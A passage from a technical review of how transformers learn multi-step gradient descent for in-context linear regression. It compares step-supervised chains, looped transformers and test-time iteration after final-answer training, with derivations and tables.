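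Theorem 3.2 sets no upper limit on k, but the lemma used in its proof applies only when k is at most a constant times log d. Some such limit is necessary because, with Gaussian inputs, a small share of prompts always has an eigenvalue above 2/η, and on those prompts the error grows with every step. If k keeps growing while n, d and η stay fixed, these prompts eventually dominate the average, and the expected loss tends to infinity.

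In the small experiment with d = 10 and η = 0.4, the threshold 2/η is 5, well above the upper edge of 2.91. Eigenvalues above the threshold are very rare, but an eigenvalue of 8 would multiply the squared error by about 10²⁸ over 41 passes. The estimate of 0.0055 for k = 40 therefore describes typical prompts, and the exact mean is far larger, although a test on a few thousand prompts would almost never show this. For large d, the problem disappears at moderate chain lengths because the largest eigenvalue stays very close to the edge.

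### The step size

A step size near zero makes every direction slow. To bring the loss down to 0.001 for d = 1000 with S = I, gradient descent needs 10 steps at η = 0.5, 63 at η = 0.1 and 653 at η = 0.01. The number of steps is proportional to log d for any fixed η, but the constant grows roughly like 1/(2η).

The upper limit of 0.9 is there because the proof requires 1 − η to be clearly larger than the random deviations of S. The proof expands around (1 − η)ᵏ, and the terms of that expansion contain powers of η/(1 − η). At η = 1 the leading term is zero and the proof method fails, but gradient descent still works. When S = I, for example, a single step of size 1 reaches w∗.

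A chain diverges if its step size exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue, and this limit depends on α. The best fixed step size for a long chain makes the error shrink equally fast along the eigenvectors with the smallest and largest eigenvalues. It equals 2 divided by the sum of those two eigenvalues, which is α/(α + 1) when they are at the Marchenko–Pastur edges.

| Examples per dimension, α | Largest stable step | Best fixed step | Error kept per pass at the best step |
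|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 94% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 20% |

The last column refers to the slowest directions. For α = 2, a step size of 0.9 lies within the theorem's interval of 0.1 to 0.9 but above the stable limit. At the upper edge of the spectrum, each pass multiplies the error by −1.62, and after 11 passes the estimated squared error is more than a hundred times that of guessing zero. From α = 10 upward, the best step is larger than 0.9, so the theorem excludes it. The interval is safe only when the condition on n also holds.

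The best fixed step also turns out to be the best single step. For large d, η∗ = n/(n + d + 1) becomes α/(α + 1), the same value as in the table. Takanami and Pehlevan reach the corresponding rate from the other side. They let a layer iterate after training on final answers alone, and for unlimited training tasks and noise-free labels their Theorem 3 states that the relative error behaves like

t^(−3/2) · (2√α/(α + 1))²ᵗ

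The last column of the table lists the fraction in brackets. With many examples per dimension, this fraction is about 2/√α, so each pass divides the squared error by about α/4.

No fixed step size makes plain gradient descent faster than this, but other methods are faster. For the Heavy-Ball method that Cai and Cao study, the textbook rate with the best fixed coefficients is 1/√α per step on the same spectrum. At α = 2, each step leaves 71 per cent of the error, compared with 94 per cent for gradient descent. The small eigenvalues slow down gradient descent in particular, so a teacher that used a better algorithm could give shorter chains for the same prompt.

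### Fewer examples than unknowns

When n is smaller than d, neither more steps nor a better algorithm can recover w∗. If we keep only the receipt that shows two apples for a total of 2, the apple price must be 1, but any pear price fits. Gradient descent starting from zero approaches (1, 0). The pear price stays at zero because each update is a combination of the input vectors in the prompt, and the only input vector here points along the apple axis.

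The labels don't depend on the part of w∗ along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. Because w∗ has no preferred direction, this part makes up a fraction 1 − α of the squared length of w∗ on average. With Gaussian weights, the best guess for this part is zero, so every method has a relative error of at least 1 − α and a loss of at least (d − n)/2. With 500 examples for 1000 weights, the loss is at least 250, however long the chain is.

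A model that has learned its update from limited data ends up above this floor. In Takanami and Pehlevan's analysis of final-answer training, the relative error of a stable model tends to

(1 − α)(τ − 1)/(τ − 2)

when the training labels have no noise, where τ is the number of training tasks per dimension. For α = 0.5 and τ = 10 this is 0.56, and it approaches the floor of 0.5 as τ grows. The excess arises because the learned V is then not an exact multiple of the identity. It tilts the updates slightly out of the subspace that the examples span, which adds errors in directions where the prompt offers no correction.

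These limits also determine how much a chain can gain over a single pass. For large d, the best single pass has a relative error of 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.1 this is 0.909, and the floor is 0.9, so a chain of any length gains less than one percentage point. With α = 0.5 a chain can lower the error from 0.67 to 0.5. The largest possible gain is at α = 1, where the error can fall from 0.5 to 0, but gradient descent needs hundreds of thousands of steps to achieve this. At α = 10 a single pass has an error of 0.09, and a chain of nine passes with the best fixed step size lowers it to about one millionth.

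## Whether gradient training finds the multi-step solution

With V = −ηI and W = I, a chain recovers w∗ almost exactly, but training may not find these values. The layer's loss is not convex, so gradient descent could end at different values depending on where it starts.

The loss is non-convex because the layer multiplies trained matrices together. Besides V and W, the layer uses a single entry, w₂₄, which multiplies the labels and should equal −1. Changing the signs of V, W and w₂₄ together leaves the output the same, so V = ηI, W = −I and w₂₄ = 1 is an equally good solution. Halfway between the two solutions, all three are zero and the layer never changes its estimate, so the loss is higher there than at either solution, which is impossible for a convex loss.

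### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that training does reach the multi-step solution, under the following conditions.

| Part of the set-up | Condition |
|---|---|
| Loss | Averaged over all possible prompts (the population loss) |
| Training method | Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps |
| Examples per prompt | n of order d·log⁵ d |
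| Teacher's step size | η between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Chain length | k = c·log d, with c·log(1/(1 − η)) above 2 |
| Entries outside V, W and w₂₄ | Zero at the start |
| V and W | Symmetric at the start, with the same eigenvectors |
| Starting eigenvalues | At most −σ for V, between σ and ½ for W |
| w₂₄ | Fixed at −1 throughout |

The constant σ is positive and must exceed 3(1 − η)/((2 − η)(k + 1)), which is 0.054 for η = 0.4 and k = 20.

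Under these conditions, the training loss falls to ε within a time of order log d + log(1/ε), so dividing the target loss by ten adds only a fixed amount of training time. The guarantee holds only down to a smallest ε of order log d / d^(c·log(1/(1 − η)) − 2). The table requires c·log(1/(1 − η)) to exceed 2 so that this minimum shrinks as d grows. For η = 0.4 and d = 1000, the chain therefore needs at least 28 steps, about four times the length at which the loss of exact gradient descent starts to shrink with d.

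Theorem 4.1 concerns the loss under teacher forcing, so it does not by itself bound the error of a model that continues from its own outputs.

### From the full layer to two numbers per direction

The proof first shows that most of the parameters can be ignored, because the entries outside V, W and w₂₄ stay at zero if they start there. Some of these entries have zero gradient on every prompt. For the rest, the gradient contains an odd number of factors of w∗, so replacing w∗ with −w∗ reverses its sign. Since w∗ and −w∗ are equally likely, the gradient averages to zero.

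The second reduction uses the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian inputs, which gives the gradients of V and W the same eigenvectors as V and W. The eigenvectors therefore stay fixed during training, and only the 2d eigenvalues change. The eigenvector directions don't interact when S = I, and they interact only weakly when n is of order d·log⁵ d.

The equations for one direction follow from the error of a single step at S = I, which depends on V and W only through their eigenvalues v and ω. With pᵢ = 1 − (1 − η)ⁱ for the share of the true weight that the teacher has found after i steps, this error is

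eᵢ = v(ωpᵢ − 1) − η(1 − η)ⁱ

Its derivative is ωpᵢ − 1 with respect to v, and vpᵢ with respect to ω. Gradient flow changes each number at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss ½ Σ eᵢ², so

dv/dt = −Σ eᵢ(ωpᵢ − 1)

dω/dt = −Σ eᵢvpᵢ

The sums run from i = 0 to k and treat the final term like the others, which for long chains changes the rates only by terms of order (1 − η)ᵏ. To the same accuracy, the sum of (1 − η)ⁱ is 1/η and the sum of (1 − η)²ⁱ is 1/(η(2 − η)). Inserting these gives

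dv/dt = −[(k + 1)(1 − ω)² + (2/η)ω(1 − ω) + ω²/(η(2 − η))]·v + ((1 − η)/(2 − η))·ω − 1

dω/dt = (k + 1 − 1/η)·v²(1 − ω) + ((1 − η)/(η(2 − η)))·v²ω + ((1 − η)/(2 − η))·v

Lemma 4.1 gives these equations with an added interaction term in each, of order at most 1/log² d, for the influence of the other directions. Both rates are zero at v = −η and ω = 1.

### Stage 1: W first, then V

The bracket in the first equation pulls v toward zero, and it is large when ω is far from 1. A layer that misreads its own estimate makes an error proportional to v at every late step, so taking smaller steps reduces the loss fastest. But ω is trained only through v, and if v comes too close to zero, the negative last term of the second equation outweighs the first term and ω moves away from 1.

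Huang and colleagues rule this out by showing that, until ω is close to 1, v always stays below

−(3/2) · (1 − η)/((2 − η)(k + 1)(1 − ω))

The lower limit on σ ensures that this holds at the start, so ω rises at a rate of at least order 1/k. Since ω needs to rise by less than 1, it gets close to 1 in a time of order k, which is of order log d. After that, ω stays close to 1 and v approaches −η exponentially.

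The next table follows one direction for k = 20 and η = 0.4, starting from v = −0.4 and ω = 0.5. The values come from solving the two equations numerically without the interaction terms, not from a published experiment.

| Training time | v | ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.77 |
| 2 | −0.31 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

Although v starts at exactly the right value, it loses half its size before it recovers, and it recovers only as ω improves.

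Training in the example is also far faster than the proof guarantees. The first part of stage 1 ends when ω reaches 1 − (k + 1)^(−7/12), or 0.83 for k = 20. That takes 1.4 units of time here, while the proof's lower bound on the speed of ω guarantees only that it takes at most about 250. The proof bounds the error in v at the end of the stage by (k + 1)^(−1/12). At k = 20 this bound is 0.78, which is larger than η, and it falls to 0.1 only for chains of a trillion steps. Theorem 4.1 therefore describes the limit of very large d, and the equations are the better guide at ordinary sizes.

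### Stage 2: many small errors

The total loss can be large even when every direction is nearly right. Suppose d = 1000, k = 28 and η = 0.4, with v correct and ω = 0.99 in every direction. Each direction then contributes 0.0002 to the loss, for a total of 0.2. For the total to fall to 0.001, ω has to be within 0.0007 of 1.

The bound on the interaction terms does not guarantee a small total error. Under this bound alone, the other directions could shift v and ω by an amount of order 1/log² d, so the eigenvalues might stop at about that distance from their targets. Each error would be small, but their sum over d directions would still grow with d.

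Huang and colleagues therefore work out what the interaction terms consist of. Apart from a remainder of order (1 − η)ᵏ, every one of them contains a remaining error as a factor. This can be the direction's own 1 − ω or v + η, or an average of such errors over all directions. The interference therefore fades as the errors do. Let E_V be the sum of (v + η)² over all directions and E_W the sum of (1 − ω)². The proof shows that

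d(E_V + E_W)/dt ≤ −E_V/(2η(2 − η)) − (η²/2)(k + 1)·E_W + α

where α is of order (1 − η)ᵏ. Both sums shrink exponentially until α stops them, which gives the log(1/ε) in the training time and the smallest ε of the theorem. The factor k + 1 also means that longer chains correct W faster. This advantage depends on adding up the step errors. If the loss averaged them instead, all rates would be k + 1 times smaller, and the training time would gain a factor of order log d.

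### The experiment with random starting values

In their experiment, Huang and colleagues dropped most of these conditions. They trained the complete layer with d = 10, n = 20 and η = 0.4, starting every entry of its two 22 × 22 matrices at a random value. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each parameter, for 750 iterations with 1,000 prompts per batch and a learning rate of 0.001.

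For chains of 20 steps, the trained matrices had the predicted form. Only 21 of the 968 entries ended up clearly different from zero: the diagonals of V and W, and w₂₄. The values were W = aI, w₂₄ = −a and V = −(η/a)I, where a depended on the starting values and could be positive or negative. The matrices compute the same gradient step for every such a, and the theorem removes this freedom by fixing w₂₄.

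The trained models reached the near-zero evaluation losses described in the previous section while running on their own outputs, whereas Theorem 4.1 covers only the training loss. But the experiment tested only one value each for the dimension and the teacher's step size, and it used far fewer examples per prompt than the theorem requires.

### Training a loop on the final answer

Training without step supervision can also find a multi-step method. A looped transformer applies the same layer L times, each time to its previous output. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) trained a looped linear-attention model with only the final answer as the target.

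Their task is to predict the label of a query, and the layer stores no weight vector. Each loop subtracts the current prediction from the labels of the examples, so the next loop works on what is still unexplained. The only matrix in their convergence proof that changes during training is a d×d matrix A. In terms of weights, one loop computes

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ + A S (w∗ − wᵢ)

This is the one-step formula with V = −A and W = I. The loop therefore reads its own intermediate results correctly from the start, whereas in weight prediction the model has to learn this from the late steps of a chain. The loop only has to learn the size and direction of the step.

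For isotropic inputs, the loss is the average of

tr (I − A^(1/2) S A^(1/2))²ᴸ

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that A comes close to the identity at the minimum if n is large enough, and that gradient flow gets near this minimum. The key step of the proof is a lower bound on the gradient: its squared length is at least a sixteenth of the loss raised to the power (2L − 1)/L. Training therefore cannot get stuck while the loss is still high.

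The bound holds only above a certain loss, which grows exponentially with the number of loops and shrinks only like 1/√n. For d = 10 and two loops, Gatmiry and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees a loss of 1 only with about 7 billion examples per prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that the guaranteed loss is worse than a single gradient step achieves, for any n, d and L. The loss in Gatmiry and colleagues' own experiments fell as they added loops, so the weakness is in the bound rather than the loops. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also found that looped linear transformers can carry out multi-step gradient descent with a reasonable number of examples when the inputs are well-conditioned.

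Huang and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 improves the training result with the estimates they developed for chains. For isotropic inputs, n of at least order d·L²·log² d and a starting A of bounded size, the loss falls to ξ after a time of order

(1/L²) · (d/ξ)^((L−1)/L)

The theorem is stated for ξ above order (L²d·log² d/n)ᴸ. The proof in the appendix requires a threshold d times higher, but this makes little difference when L is of order log d. With that many loops, the loss can be smaller than any chosen power of 1/d, so looping provably achieves a lower loss than a single pass.

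The training time that suffices is now a power of d/ξ. With ten loops, dividing the target loss by ten multiplies this time by about 8, whereas in Theorem 4.1 it only adds a constant to the time.

### Why the loop learns more slowly

The reason for the power is easiest to see when S = I and A = aI. Each direction then has the loss (1 − a)²ᴸ, which is very flat around its minimum at a = 1 when L is large. Gradient flow has an exact solution in this case, and the table gives the results for a start at a = 0, again calculated from the formula.

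| Loops L | Loss per direction at a = 0.5 | Time to a loss of 10⁻⁶ | Time to a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 789 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 698 | 2.8 × 10³³ |

Ten steps of half the right size solve the task almost perfectly, so the final answer contains hardly any information about the size of a single step. With step supervision, a step of the wrong size produces an error on the first pass, however long the chain is. In the example with k = 20 above, v and ω were within one per cent of their correct values after about 4.4 units of time.

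The same flatness would appear if the model predicted weights instead of a label. If a weight-prediction model with W = I ran L passes on its own outputs, and only the last output were compared with w∗, its loss at V = −aI would be half the expression for label prediction. Gatmiry and colleagues also saw the effect in experiments with d = 10, where A approached the identity more slowly with more loops.

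This suggests that intermediate targets make the multi-step solution easier to reach, but it doesn't prove a separation between the two kinds of training. Theorems 4.1 and 4.3 only give upper bounds on the training time needed, so neither rules out faster training. They also concern different tasks and different trained matrices, and one loss sums k + 1 errors while the other has only one, so their gradient-flow times are not directly comparable. An optimiser like Adam, which enlarges small gradients, could shorten the slow phase considerably.

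The exact times in the table don't prove a separation either. They hold for S = I, where one loop is enough and trains quickly. More loops become useful when the eigenvalues of S differ, and then no single step size suits every direction. This makes the loss less flat, so the true training time may be well below the bound. Proving a separation would require a lower bound on the time for final-answer training, for the same task and matrices.

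### Does the set-up build in the result?

In Theorem 4.1, training starts with the unused entries at zero, V with the right sign, and V and W sharing their eigenvectors, so it only has to adjust 2d numbers. The same pattern emerged in the experiment when training started from random matrices, which is good evidence against the objection that the theorem's starting point already contains most of the answer.

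The formula for the loss also suggests that the proof assumes V and W are aligned mainly for convenience. With S = I and w₂₄ = −1, the output depends on the matrices only through V and the product VW, and the loss is convex in these two. If training converges to a point where V is invertible, the gradients with respect to both V and VW are zero there, so the point is the global minimum. This holds whether or not V and W share eigenvectors.

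The starting values must still meet some condition for training to succeed. The equations for a single direction have a second stationary point at v = 0 and ω = (2 − η)/(1 − η). It is a saddle, so training leaves it after almost any small disturbance. For η = 0.4, it lies at ω = 8/3. If ω starts well above this value, for example at 5 with k = 20, v tends to zero, ω grows without limit, and the layer never learns to take a proper step. Small random starting values avoid this region.

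The objection applies more strongly to the teacher. Every target except the last is a gradient-descent step, and the layer can represent such a step exactly, so the model can hardly reach a low loss without copying the teacher. This is true even with random starting values. Theorem 4.1 shows that training can learn this method from demonstrations even though the loss is not convex, but it doesn't show that the model would discover the method by itself.

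The looped transformer comes closer to discovering the multi-step solution, since it learned gradient descent without training on any intermediate steps. But its design already fixes W = I, so training only has to learn the step. Cai and Cao's model found a method that its teacher had not shown, but it started from weights already trained with step supervision.

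## What a model trained only on final answers can do by iterating

A model trained only on final answers learns to estimate w∗ in one pass from an empty slot. At test time, it can still take many steps by repeating the same pass with its last estimate as input. If this works reliably, a model can reason in several steps without training on a chain, and step supervision seems much less necessary.

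Two papers calculate when iterating works. Javanmard and colleagues (ICLR 2026) assume unlimited training tasks and inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Takanami and Pehlevan (June 2026, NeurIPS 2026 spotlight) assume a limited number of training tasks and isotropic inputs, which vary equally in all directions.

### The update learned in one pass

Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the inputs along its eigenvectors. With W = I and an empty slot, the training loss is a quadratic function of V, so gradient descent with a small enough step reaches the minimum from any starting V. Javanmard and colleagues find that this minimum is V = −Γ⁻¹, where

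Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (tr(Λ)/n) I

For isotropic inputs, Γ⁻¹ is n/(n + d + 1) times the identity, which is the best single gradient step again. When the trained layer runs on its own outputs, each pass computes

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − Γ⁻¹ S (wᵢ − w∗)

This resembles Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Here that matrix is S, and the exact method would reach w∗ in one step if S is invertible. Because V is fixed, the layer can only learn an approximate inverse of Λ, the average of S.

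Even an approximate inverse helps a lot when the variances differ. Suppose they are 2 and ½, like the eigenvalues in the receipts example, and the training prompts have 100 examples each. On a long test prompt, one pass leaves 2 per cent of the first error and 6 per cent of the second. One step of plain gradient descent with η = 0.4 leaves 20 and 80 per cent.

### Task hardness

Along a direction with variance λ, each pass on a long test prompt leaves a fraction (λ + tr(Λ)) / ((n + 1)λ + tr(Λ)) of the error. The fraction is largest for the smallest eigenvalue, so Javanmard and colleagues define the hardness of a task as

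Hard(Λ) = tr(Λ) / λ_min(Λ)

They interpret the eigenvectors as skills and the eigenvalues as the strength of each skill. A hard task includes skills that the examples rarely exercise. Multiplying all inputs by a constant doesn't change the hardness, and for isotropic inputs it equals d. After t passes, the expected squared error is at most about

d (1 + n/(1 + Hard))^(−2t)

The paper has k in place of t and applies the bound to wₖ₊₁. The estimates start at w₀ = 0, so wₖ₊₁ is the result of k + 1 passes and the exponent is off by one. At k = 0, for example, the paper's formula gives w₁ = 0, although the first pass already moves the estimate. The error makes the printed bound only slightly too loose.

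The next table shows how many passes reduce the squared error from 10 to below 0.01 when d = 10, calculated from the bound. In the skewed task, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10, which gives a hardness of 29.

| Examples per training prompt, n | Passes, isotropic task | Passes, skewed task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 |

Longer chains at test time can therefore make up for shorter prompts in training, but not for short prompts at test time, because the bound requires the number of test examples, m, to be at least of order t²d.

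Even that condition is too weak when n is large. For a single pass, Javanmard and colleagues give a separate bound with two terms, (d/n²)(1 + Hard)² and (d/m)(1 + Hard). The second term comes from random variation in S between test prompts, and the bound for chains omits it. With d = 10 isotropic dimensions and n = m = 1000, the two terms are 0.0012 and 0.11, and the exact error is 0.109. The chain formula would underestimate the error after one pass by a factor of about 90. The formula is reliable only when the test prompts are much longer than the training prompts.

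### Directions missing from the training data

Γ comes from the training inputs, but the test inputs may have a different covariance. Suppose the test inputs have variance σ along an eigenvector of Γ with eigenvalue γ. Each pass then multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − σ/γ. If σ is more than twice γ, the estimate overshoots by more than its previous error, so the error grows with every pass.

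This can happen because the layer takes its largest steps along the directions in which the training inputs varied least. Those steps are correct as long as the variation stays small, but they are far too large when the test inputs vary strongly in the same directions.

Javanmard and colleagues tested this by training a linear layer with d = 10 on 5,000 examples for 1,000 epochs, with no chains in training and the same prompt length in training and testing. When the training and test inputs had the same distribution, extra passes reduced the error and compensated for shorter prompts. When they trained on inputs with the skewed covariance from the table above and tested on isotropic inputs of the same average length, extra passes increased the error, and longer prompts made it worse.

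The formula for Γ explains the odd-looking effect of prompt length. The term tr(Λ)/n, which keeps the steps small in weak directions, shrinks as n grows. The error grows once the largest eigenvalue of Γ⁻¹S exceeds 2. The following values are large-d estimates of this eigenvalue, calculated from the formulas for the prompt lengths of 10, 20 and 30 that Javanmard and colleagues used in the matched test.

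| Examples per prompt | Isotropic training | Skewed training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 2.63 |
| 30 | 1.82 | 2.78 |

The short test prompts contribute to the failure. With unlimited test examples, the same mismatch would make the error grow only if the training prompts had more than 65 examples.

A better mixture of training tasks can prevent the problem. Javanmard and colleagues choose each task's share so that the average training covariance is as close as possible to the target task's covariance. They tested this on a hard target in 1,000 dimensions with 200 training tasks, which covered either 20 or 100 directions and had either similar or steeply falling eigenvalues. The method gave more weight to tasks with more directions and more steeply falling eigenvalues. With these weights, the error fell as the chain grew, but it rose when they used all tasks equally or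 only the easy ones. The method needs the target task's covariance in advance, which is a strong requirement outside a synthetic experiment.

### The experiments on larger models

Javanmard and colleagues repeated the first two tests with a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters. The task still had ten dimensions, and the prompts had 20, 30 or 40 examples. Longer chains again helped when the training and test inputs matched and hurt when the training inputs were skewed.

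This network trained with chains, however, so the experiment doesn't show what final-answer training can do. It suggests that poor coverage is also a problem for models that have seen chains. An additional experiment with the linear layer also suggests this. The layer started from random matrices and trained with chains of two or four steps, and the four-step chains gave higher error under the mismatch.

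The third experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters. Javanmard and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune one copy on greatest common divisors (GCD) and another on the roots of polynomials. They then tested the original model and both copies on GCD problems and sorted the answers by the length of the chain the model wrote. The last column is the weighted average of the other two.

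| Model | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 2,000 characters | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4% correct (30% of problems) | 27.2% correct (70%) | 28.2% |
| Trained on GCD | 75% correct (15%) | 38.4% correct (85%) | 43.9% |
| Trained on polynomials | 29% correct (32%) | 20.8% correct (68%) | 23.4% |

The polynomial model scores about one point below the original on short chains and six points below on long ones. Javanmard and colleagues take this as confirmation that longer reasoning is harmful when the training data doesn't cover the task.

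The table can't establish that, because nobody controlled the length of the chains. Length depended on the model and the problem, so each column contains different problems for different models. The GCD model also does much worse on long chains, and its lead over the original shrinks from 45 points to 11. The simplest explanation is that harder problems lead to longer chains, as Javanmard and colleagues note. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, they would have to make one model solve the same problems with chains of different lengths.

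### When the number of tasks is limited

Even with perfectly matched inputs, iteration can fail if the model has seen too few tasks. Takanami and Pehlevan fix W = I and fit V to M training tasks by least squares, with a vanishing penalty on its size. After t passes the error is

w∗ − wₜ = (I + VS)ᵗ w∗

The part of w∗ that no fixed V can predict from Sw∗ acts like noise in the fit, so the fitted V differs from a multiple of the identity by a random amount that shrinks as τ = M/d grows. Running the model for t passes applies this deviation t times.

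The result depends on whether τ is above a critical value τ_c.

| Regime | Condition | Error over many passes |
|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | τ < τ_c | Grows exponentially, often after an initial fall |
| Polynomial decay | τ = τ_c and α > 1 | Falls to zero like 1/√t |
| Saturation | τ > τ_c and α < 1 | Settles above zero |
| Exponential decay | τ > τ_c and α > 1 | Falls to zero exponentially |

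Takanami and Pehlevan's formula for τ_c includes label noise. Without noise and for α > 1 it simplifies to

τ_c = 1 + (α + 3) / (α(α − 1))

At α = 2 this is 3.5. The table shows the relative error at this α for different numbers of tasks, calculated from their formulas. The last column is the factor by which each pass multiplies the error once the chain is long.

| Tasks per dimension, τ | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes | Long-run factor per pass |
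|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The first four passes reduce the error in every row, including the two below τ_c, so a short test wouldn't reveal the later failure. For τ = 2, the error reaches its minimum of about 0.23 after seven passes, but by about the twentieth pass the estimate is worse than guessing zero.

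The failure begins with overshooting, because final-answer training picks the step that gets closest to w∗ in one pass, and this step is large. Even with unlimited tasks, at α = 2 it overshoots in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, where each pass reverses the error and keeps 94 per cent of it. A small random deviation in V is enough to push this fraction above 100 per cent, so that the error grows with each pass. At α = 1 there is no margin, and τ_c is infinite.

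Below α = 1 the threshold τ_c is finite again, so more examples in the prompt can increase the error of a long chain. With τ = 10, the error settles at 0.56 for α = 0.5, where τ_c is 6, but grows without limit for α = 1.1, where τ_c is about 38.

Label noise in training makes the iteration more stable because the layer learns a smaller step. If the noise has the same variance as the labels themselves, τ_c at α = 2 falls from 3.5 to 1.4. Noise in the test labels doesn't change τ_c, but for a stable model with α > 1 it adds σ²/(α − 1) to the final error, where σ² is the ratio of the noise variance to the label variance.

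### When to stop

A model below the threshold can still be useful if it stops iterating early enough. Takanami and Pehlevan find that the best number of passes grows as 1/(τ_c − τ) when τ approaches τ_c from below. With that many passes, the error falls only as one over the square root of the number of passes.

For α = 2 without noise, the formulas give a best stopping point of about 8.25/(3.5 − τ) passes when τ is close to the threshold of 3.5. With τ = 3.4, the model should stop after about 80 passes, with a relative error of about 0.005. The estimate isn't accurate further from the threshold. At τ = 2 it gives five or six passes, but the error is lowest after seven.

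Most of these results lack a complete proof. Takanami and Pehlevan prove the rate of decay for unlimited tasks, but they derive the error formula for limited tasks using statistical physics methods and don't justify every approximation. Their derivations of τ_c and the stopping rule also assume that a particular singularity of a generating function dominates. In their simulations, the error approaches the predicted curves as d grows. At finite d, it tends to be higher than predicted after many passes, so the useful chains may be somewhat shorter than the formulas imply.

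### Where the model learns to read its own estimate

Both theories assume a correct W or start from one, because training from an empty slot can't change W. Even a small error in its starting value would therefore persist. In Javanmard and colleagues' theorem, W starts as c times the identity, and the entry that multiplies the labels is fixed at −c. If W started as 1.1c times the identity instead, the training loss and the learned V would be the same, but at test time the estimate would settle at w∗/1.1, 9 per cent too small.

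Final-answer training can learn W if the slot isn't empty. Takanami and Pehlevan trained all the matrices of a linear layer, with w∗ as the only target and a random vector as the starting estimate. The block W came close to the identity, and closer with more tasks and examples. This agrees with the earlier calculation that random starting estimates make ω = 1 the best value.

They also trained a layer with softmax attention in this way. Both models used d = 50 and noise-free labels, and were trained for 3,000 steps on a fixed set of tasks and tested on 4,096 new ones. With few training tasks, both overthought. With more tasks, the error either fell steadily or levelled off, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. The softmax model improved more slowly, possibly because the softmax limits the size of each update. The main pattern thus doesn't depend on fixing W or on linear attention.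 However, the researchers supply the random starting estimate, which is already a kind of intermediate state.

Another way to train W is to let the model iterate during training and compare only its last output with w∗. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, analyse this for the same layer with unlimited examples. Unlike a looped transformer with W = I, their model has to learn both V and W. The inputs are isotropic, but their variance is either γ₁ or γ₂, with equal probability. Let a be the mean of the two variances and b half their difference. For an even number k of passes, the training loss can reach zero, and it does so only at

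W = (1 − (b/a)ᵏ) I and V W = −(1/a) I

As k grows, W approaches the identity and the layer approaches gradient descent. If the variances are 1 and 3, the factor in W is 0.75 for k = 2, 0.94 for k = 4 and 0.999 for k = 10. On inputs with variance 2, which does not occur in training, the relative squared error falls from 0.11 to 0.004 and then to about one millionth, although the training loss is zero in all three cases.

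A model trained with a short chain still develops an error when it runs for longer. With k = 2, the estimate is exact on the training variances after two passes, but with more passes it settles a third too high. With k = 10, the final error is 0.1 per cent. Both final errors are calculated from the solution, not taken from the paper.

Xue and colleagues show that final answers can determine W without any intermediate targets. But this requires at least two different input variances, because with only one, a family of values for W gives zero loss. They also restrict V and W to matrices with the same eigenvectors, and describe the lowest-loss solutions without proving that training reaches them.

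### How many training tasks each method needs

Results from two papers by Takanami and Pehlevan allow a rough comparison of data needs. After final-answer training, a long chain is stable if τ exceeds τ_c. In their later paper, they found that with step supervision and α > 1, the model recovers gradient descent exactly if φ = τ(k − 1) exceeds 1, so τ must exceed 1/(k − 1). For α < 1, φ must exceed 1/α. The comparison below is calculated from these conditions for noise-free labels and does not appear in either paper.

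| Examples per dimension, α | Tasks per dimension, final answers only | Tasks per dimension, chains with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.25 |

For d = 1000 and α = 2, this means 3,500 tasks with final answers or 250 tasks with five-step chains, a ratio of 14. Much of the difference arises because each chain supplies five target vectors. The 250 chains contain 1,250 targets, so the ratio per target is 2.8. Step supervision therefore helps most when new tasks are scarce but writing out more steps for each task is easy.

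The two set-ups also differ in ways that limit the comparison.

| | Final-answer training | Step supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learns | V, the update | W, the reading of the estimate |
| What the researchers supply | W = I | V = −ηI, with a suitable η |
| Target | w∗, which one pass can't reach exactly | The next gradient step, which one pass can reach exactly |
| Meaning of the threshold | The error stops growing with the chain | The model copies gradient descent exactly |

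Each method is given the matrix that the other has to learn. A fair test would train V and W together under both methods, but the threshold for that case is unknown. The difference in targets probably matters most. A chain gives exact equations for W, and a limited number of them determine it completely. Training on final answers provides only noisy information about the best V, and the noise disappears only as the number of tasks goes to infinity.

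The thresholds also don't account for how fast the models converge. Takanami and Pehlevan's simulations of step supervision at α = 2 used a teacher with η = 0.15. A perfect copy of this teacher takes 356 passes to reduce the slowest-decaying error a hundredfold. A model trained on final answers from unlimited tasks takes only 79, because it learns the best fixed step size. With plenty of tasks, final-answer training can therefore produce the better iterative solver, if the model already reads its own estimates correctly.

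## Intermediate steps in parity, Markov chains and other simple tasks

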